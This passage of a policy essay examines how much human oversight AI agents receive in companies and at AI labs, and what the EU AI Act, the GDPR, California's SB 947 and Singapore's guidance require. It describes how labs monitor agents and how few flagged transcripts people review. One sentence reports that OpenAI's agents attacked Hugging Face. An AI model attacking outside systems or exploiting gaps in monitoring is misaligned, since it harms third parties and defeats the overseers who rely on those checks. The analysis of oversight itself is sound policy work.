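In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents what companies do with an agent after connecting it to their own systems. Products and API calls don't show this. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom were working on systems in full use or in a pilot.

Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes typically ran for many more. Teams told interviewers they limited the number of steps on purpose, because harder problems and unpredictable plans made longer runs less reliable.

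However, a short run doesn't guarantee that a person decides anything important. An agent that sends a customer a refund on its third step and stops on its fifth has paid out money before anyone checks its work. The actions an agent may take within its ten steps matter as much as the number of steps it takes.

The interviews are somewhat reassuring on this point. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step, but it can't skip the review or start negotiating with the insurer. Another agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change those systems. A third recommends a repair, which an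 engineer carries out.

The last two are examples of suggestion. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox and tested the results rigorously before using them. These companies got much of their control by limiting what the agent could do, and used people mainly at the end. The shop's owner could do the same by giving her email agent no access to the refund system.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of respondents relied on people to evaluate their agents' output. This is weak evidence of approval gates, because the figure comes from only 31 answers and includes evaluation during development. In some of the companies they interviewed, a language model scored each response and employees saw only the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest, so a high-scoring response could go out unread.

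This is the best support for Falconer's forecast, since most of these systems paused for human input and many only made recommendations. But the sample is small and not random. The researchers started with contacts at large technology companies and advertised the survey at events on agents, at a university course and through their own networks. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also closed in October 2025, before several of the changes described above.

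### Inside two AI laboratories

AI companies probably give their own agents more freedom than most employers do, so their practice may show where others will go next. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026 to track how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 developed by the research group Epoch AI. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no one involved.

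Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of all the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. The 26% is part of that 90%, so roughly two-thirds of the work was at AL3, where people still directed it closely.

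By this measure, none of the work is fully autonomous, but a person supervising at AL4 can't be approving each action. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made over a billion decisions in August, or roughly a thousand a day per agent. Software checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks completed actions and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the highest-priority ones.

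That is one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the company-wide safety review depends very little on people looking at individual actions. People may still read more than 50 transcripts in total, because the employee who gave an agent its task may follow the work or check the result. The measurements come from Anthropic's own records, such as Slack messages, and the company has said that outside evaluators will get access to its systems and data.

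OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. The company's agents took on longer tasks during the year, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is evidence that agents still need people, but nearly half of those tasks may have needed no intervention. The figure covers only tasks that succeeded and whose outcome OpenAI could determine, so it doesn't show how often an agent failed because nobody stepped in.

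By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. The ratio had passed one to one only in June. Researchers who did nothing but watch their agents could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. They also have research to do, so most of that work must go on without anyone watching it closely. These agents are like the one that announces 40 actions an hour, except that they don't wait for objections.

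### How the claim fares

| Unit | Do most stop short of full autonomy? | Do most suggest, ask or leave time for a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Yes, about 18 to 21 of the 30 in the Index | Unclear, since many ask only before risky steps |
| Tool calls | Probably, at least for Claude | Unknown, because a person in the loop may not be deciding anything |
| Claude Code sessions | Yes, if the user stays at her screen | Probably less often since August 2026 |
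| Agents in companies | Yes, in a small sample from 2025 | Often, though some act for several steps first |
| Research at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, by their own accounts | Probably not, since people mostly set tasks and supervise |

The first claim holds in every count, partly because it is easy to meet. An agent is fully autonomous only if nobody can steer it, and most companies have good reasons not to build such an agent. The claim fails for some kinds of agent, such as enterprise agents that start when an email arrives and browser agents that don't accept corrections. If companies run these agents around the clock, they could make more tool calls than supervised agents, as the price checker did in the furniture shop.

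The second claim fit 2025 better than late 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that a growing share of Claude sessions were long-running tasks, whereas a year earlier most had been conversations. In a conversation, the person sees each answer before anything else happens. During a long task, she has one clear decision to make at the start and another at the end, and she can interrupt in between if she is there.

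Setbacks have not reversed this so far. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training and shut down part of its research system, then brought the system back with stronger restrictions and wider monitoring. Those measures limit what agents can do and make misbehaviour easier to detect, but they don't require a researcher to approve each step.

Pan and colleagues think that regular human involvement may remain a deliberate design choice even when agents become reliable enough to work without it. That seems plausible for the clinicians' agent, because an insurer may want a person to be accountable for the request. It seems less likely for the engineer who supervises four coding agents at once, because she would have to stop one to read another's question, and she can already let software answer on her behalf.

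## What law and policy require of the human part

Few laws would stop an engineer from letting software answer her agents' questions. Legislators have concentrated on decisions that could seriously harm someone else, such as refusing a loan or firing an employee. Even for these decisions, they rarely specify an arrangement. They require that people be able to oversee a system, or forbid decisions that software makes alone, and leave companies to work out whether a suggestion, an approval gate, a veto window or an off-switch is enough.

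### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, education, policing or border control, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that books travel is not. Legislators have postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of draft guidelines.

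Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must deliver a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
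- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The duty concerning over-reliance is weaker than it sounds, because a recruiter can know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and still accept the agent's first ten names at the end of a long day. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an uneven split of responsibility between the companies that supply a system and those that use it. The supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applicants the recruiter has to review in an hour.

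Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve every action. Overseers need the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they don't have to use them each time. Oversight must also match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting where people use it.

The article does require approval in one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if that check would be disproportionate, and these may well be the fields that use such systems most. Since legislators wrote an explicit approval rule for this case, they presumably didn't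 intend one for the others.

It is less clear whether a log and an off-switch would be enough. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and emails the unsuccessful ones. A gate before the emails would let the recruiter override the ranking, and so would a veto window if she had time to check the ranking. With only a log and an off-switch, as at L5, she could halt the agent but couldn't take back a rejection an applicant had already read. That seems hard to reconcile with her right to override or reverse the output. If the agent only handed her a ranked list at the end, she could ignore it, and L5 would be easier to defend. Courts haven't tested this reading, because the duties don't apply yet.

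The Commission confirms in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents fall under the same rules as other AI systems. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and gives no advice there on checkpoints or approval fatigue. Under the draft guidelines that Mondaq summarises, adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, and several agents that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system. An employer therefore couldn't escape the rules by having one agent rank the applicants and another send the emails.

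*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act faces serious obstacles because legislators wrote it before agents were in wide use. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. No single allocation is correct, so the Act's accuracy requirement is hard to apply. The overseer also has to notice when the agent performs badly, but has no agreed standard of good performance.

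### A loan officer who always follows the score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. Refusing a loan can qualify. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

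Suppose a loan officer receives 400 applications in a month, each with a score from a credit agency (the figures are invented). Ninety fall below the bank's threshold, and he refuses all 90. He grants the other 310. Whether the bank's decisions were solely automated depends on facts that these totals leave out:

- If he never opened a file, he had no influence on the result.
- If he read the files but the bank didn't let him depart from the score, he had no influence either.
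- If he read every file, was free to overrule the score and happened to agree with it each time, he took a real part in the decision.

Guidance that Europe's data protection authorities completed in 2018 requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, the bank's decisions fall outside Article 22 only when the officer who reviews them reads the files and can overrule the score.

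The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to its customers. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

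If the loan officer's answers depend heavily on the score, the agency that calculated it has made an automated decision, however long and carefully he reviews each file. The bank could measure this dependence by giving him old applications with the scores altered. He is drawing strongly on the score if his answers change whenever it does, but it has little influence if he reaches the same answers from the applicants' income and debts.

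A suggestion or an approval gate can therefore satisfy Article 22 if the reviewer actually considers the case. A veto window satisfies it only for the cases the reviewer examines. If refusals go out at five o'clock unless the reviewer objects, and the reviewer was in a meeting all afternoon, software alone made those decisions.

Where the GDPR lets the bank automate everything, the applicant's right to human intervention works rather like a reversal window, except that she reports the mistake herself, so the bank doesn't depend on an overseer to notice it. She will almost certainly notice a refusal, and she may know that the agency has confused her with someone of the same name. But she has to know about her right and have time to use it, and a loan that arrives a month late may be no use if she has lost the house.

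### Firing decisions in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced it, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). His office pointed to software that had led employers to fire people by mistake.

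Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when it disciplines or fires someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for that decision.

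National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer checks his file and finds that he was on protected leave, so the employer can't discipline him because of the flag.

The reviewer catches this mistake because she looks at something other than the timecards. But the law also lets her corroborate the output with the same data the software used, and here the timecards would show the same absences. An employer could formally comply by having her confirm that the software had counted correctly. The law also doesn't specify how much time, training or independence she must have.

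Under the law, a manager who receives a suggestion from software may decide for his own reasons, but he needs corroboration if he relies primarily on the suggestion. An approval gate meets this requirement if the reviewer checks the evidence before approving. A system that dismissed people on Friday unless a manager objected would not meet it, because failing to object is not corroboration. An off-switch would not be enough either.

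National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and expects litigation over it. The loan officer shows why this will be difficult, since a manager who agrees with the software every time may or may not be relying on it. The law partly deals with this by making the employer prove its case. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to show that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. (The drafting is untidy, because this clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" at the point where one would expect it to mention termination.)

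An employee who loses his job this way must receive a separate notice stating that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision, and naming a human contact. He can ask for a description of the data about him, but he can't sue under the law. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed the right to sue from an earlier draft and left enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

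The law does not cover hiring or independent contractors. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered both. So if the courier whose app sets his quota is a contractor, the app's owner could still drop him without anyone reviewing the decision.

| Rule | Suggestion | Approval gate | Veto window | Log and off-switch |
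|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Yes, if the person can understand and reject it | Yes, on the same condition | Probably, if she has time to check | Doubtful where she can't reverse the action |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes, if two people confirm the match before anyone acts | Yes, with two approvals | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the person really decides | Yes, if he examines the case | Only for cases he examines | Only under an exception |
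| SB 947 | Yes, with corroboration if the employer mainly relies on it | Yes, with the same corroboration | No | No |

### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's guidance deals with agents much more directly than these laws do. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints. It suggests four kinds:

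- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or paying someone
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything that users choose to add, such as purchases above a certain amount

Most of these require a person's approval before particular classes of action. The checkpoint for unusual behaviour is different because software has to flag the behaviour before a person can decide whether to allow it. This checkpoint could catch a risky step that nobody had thought to list, but it would miss a harmful action that looked ordinary.

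The framework acknowledges that people suffer from alert fatigue and automation bias, and that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. To address this, it recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures, regularly auditing whether their oversight works, and monitoring agents automatically as well. It also recommends letting people edit a plan, not just accept or refuse it.

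Its advice to keep approval requests short and clear, without long logs, should be followed with care, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved unsafe requests most often when they saw only a short description. A request therefore has to be easy to read and still include what the reviewer needs.

The list of checkpoints is also hard to apply at scale. The furniture shop's owner can approve 20 replies a day. If a company's agent sends 5,000, reviewing them would take about 42 hours a day, even at 30 seconds each. That is full-time work for five or six people, and it is the sort of repetitive work that causes alert fatigue. Under the framework, organisations decide which messages are significant enough to need approval, and this choice largely determines whether the reviewers can do their job.

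IMDA updated the framework in May 2026 with case studies, including some on automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, the standards institute NIST's voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risk advises organisations to define, assess and document how people oversee AI, but it doesn't prescribe approval steps for agents.

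### Certifying a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose a more formal tool, an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest of their five levels at which an agent may run. It would work as follows:

1. The developer picks a level and writes an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher.
2. The developer gives the case and a working copy of the agent to an outside body. This could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.
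3. The outside body runs its own private tests.
4. If the results support the case, it issues the certificate, which other developers and agents can read. If not, the developer revises the agent or the case.
5. The developer renews the certificate whenever the agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings change. Minor updates could go through more quickly.

For example, if the furniture shop's email agent gained a tool for issuing refunds, its developer would have to renew the certificate, because the agent would now need approval in situations the outside body had never tested.

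The tests would build on assisted evaluation, in which a tester adds more help each round until the agent passes. The helper, a person or another AI, steps in when asked and records what help the agent needed. Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so a tester could save money by starting at the level she expects and moving up or down from there.

But this method measures how much help an agent needs, whereas an L3 certificate has to guarantee that the agent won't continue without its user. To check this, the tester should also leave some of the agent's questions unanswered and see whether it waits.

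Users' settings are a bigger problem. Even in Feng and colleagues' example of an L4 agent, the user chooses which actions need her approval. Suppose the outside body tests the shop's agent when it is set to ask before every email, and certifies it for L4. The owner then clicks "don't ask again" and sets the agent to answer new messages overnight. Nobody can steer the agent during those replies, so for each of them it is in effect at L5. Yet its model, prompts, tools and surroundings haven't changed, and Feng and colleagues don't list a change of settings among the reasons for renewal.

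If the outside body tested each agent at its most permissive setting, many general-purpose agents would get L4 or L5, and a buyer would learn very little from the certificate. Testing the default setting instead would make the certificate misleading wherever users had changed that setting, as many Claude Code users have.

A better solution would be to make the certified level a ceiling in the software, so that users could add approval steps but couldn't remove the ones the certificate depends on. IMDA describes a similar arrangement, in which an organisation sets the boundaries and its users may add their own. Someone who wanted the agent to run freely in a sandbox could use a separate certificate for that environment.

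Even an accurate certificate wouldn't be a safety rating. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. If the approver accepts the request without checking it, the two agents hardly differ.

### Required approval or the power to intervene

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued against rules that make people approve every action, on the grounds that they would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. It said regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in when it matters. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents, which are worth more to customers if they stop less often. Even so, the evidence of rubber-stamping makes it hard to defend requiring approval for every action.

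People who favour mandatory approval can limit it to a few grave decisions, such as dismissals, where they have a strong case.

A requirement that a person approve each decision is easier to enforce than a requirement that a person be able to intervene. An inspector can see from a record who approved a dismissal and when. To find out whether a manager could have intervened effectively, the inspector would have to study the manager's screen, training and workload, mostly using information from the employer. A company that wanted to save money could describe almost any dashboard with a stop button as effective oversight.

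The delay that an approval step adds, which Anthropic counts as a drawback, also limits how much harm a faulty system can do before anyone notices. Suppose software wrongly recommends firing 5,000 people. If a reviewer has to spend 20 minutes corroborating each case, the batch would take almost 1,700 hours, and she would probably notice the error within the first few dozen cases. If the dismissals go ahead unless someone intervenes, all 5,000 people could have lost their jobs by the time a manager opens the log.

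The most important argument for requiring human approval is accountability. Someone who must approve a dismissal has to be prepared to give reasons for it, and the employee has a person to question. Without that approval, the manager can blame the software, the software's maker can blame the employer's settings, and the employee may never learn who decided. IMDA warns that responsibility can become diffuse in this way when several companies help build and run an agent.

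A common objection to requiring a reviewer is that the reviewer may become a scapegoat, like the writer of the summer reading list. The danger is serious if the law punishes whoever gave the final approval. SB 947 reduces it by penalising the employer, but would protect reviewers better if it also guaranteed them enough time to review.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that there is no evidence that human oversight works. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a milder warning against treating it as a panacea. The first claim goes too far, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better with more informative screens. The same result suggests that a law may achieve little if it requires a reviewer without addressing what she sees.

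Results from rubber-stamping studies also may not apply to dismissals. A manager who dismisses three people a year, knows them and has to face them afterwards has much more reason to read the file than Anthropic's testers had to read a command. Mandatory approval therefore makes most sense for decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse. In November 2026, the European Commission's science and ethics advisers similarly called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

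For everything else, regulators could make the power to intervene easier to enforce by measuring how well people use it. They could require a company to plant errors among its agent's proposals and report how many its staff stop. A company whose reviewers caught only five of 100 planted errors would fail, even if its records showed a prompt approval for every action. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the company would need a reliable way to cancel any that its staff approved.
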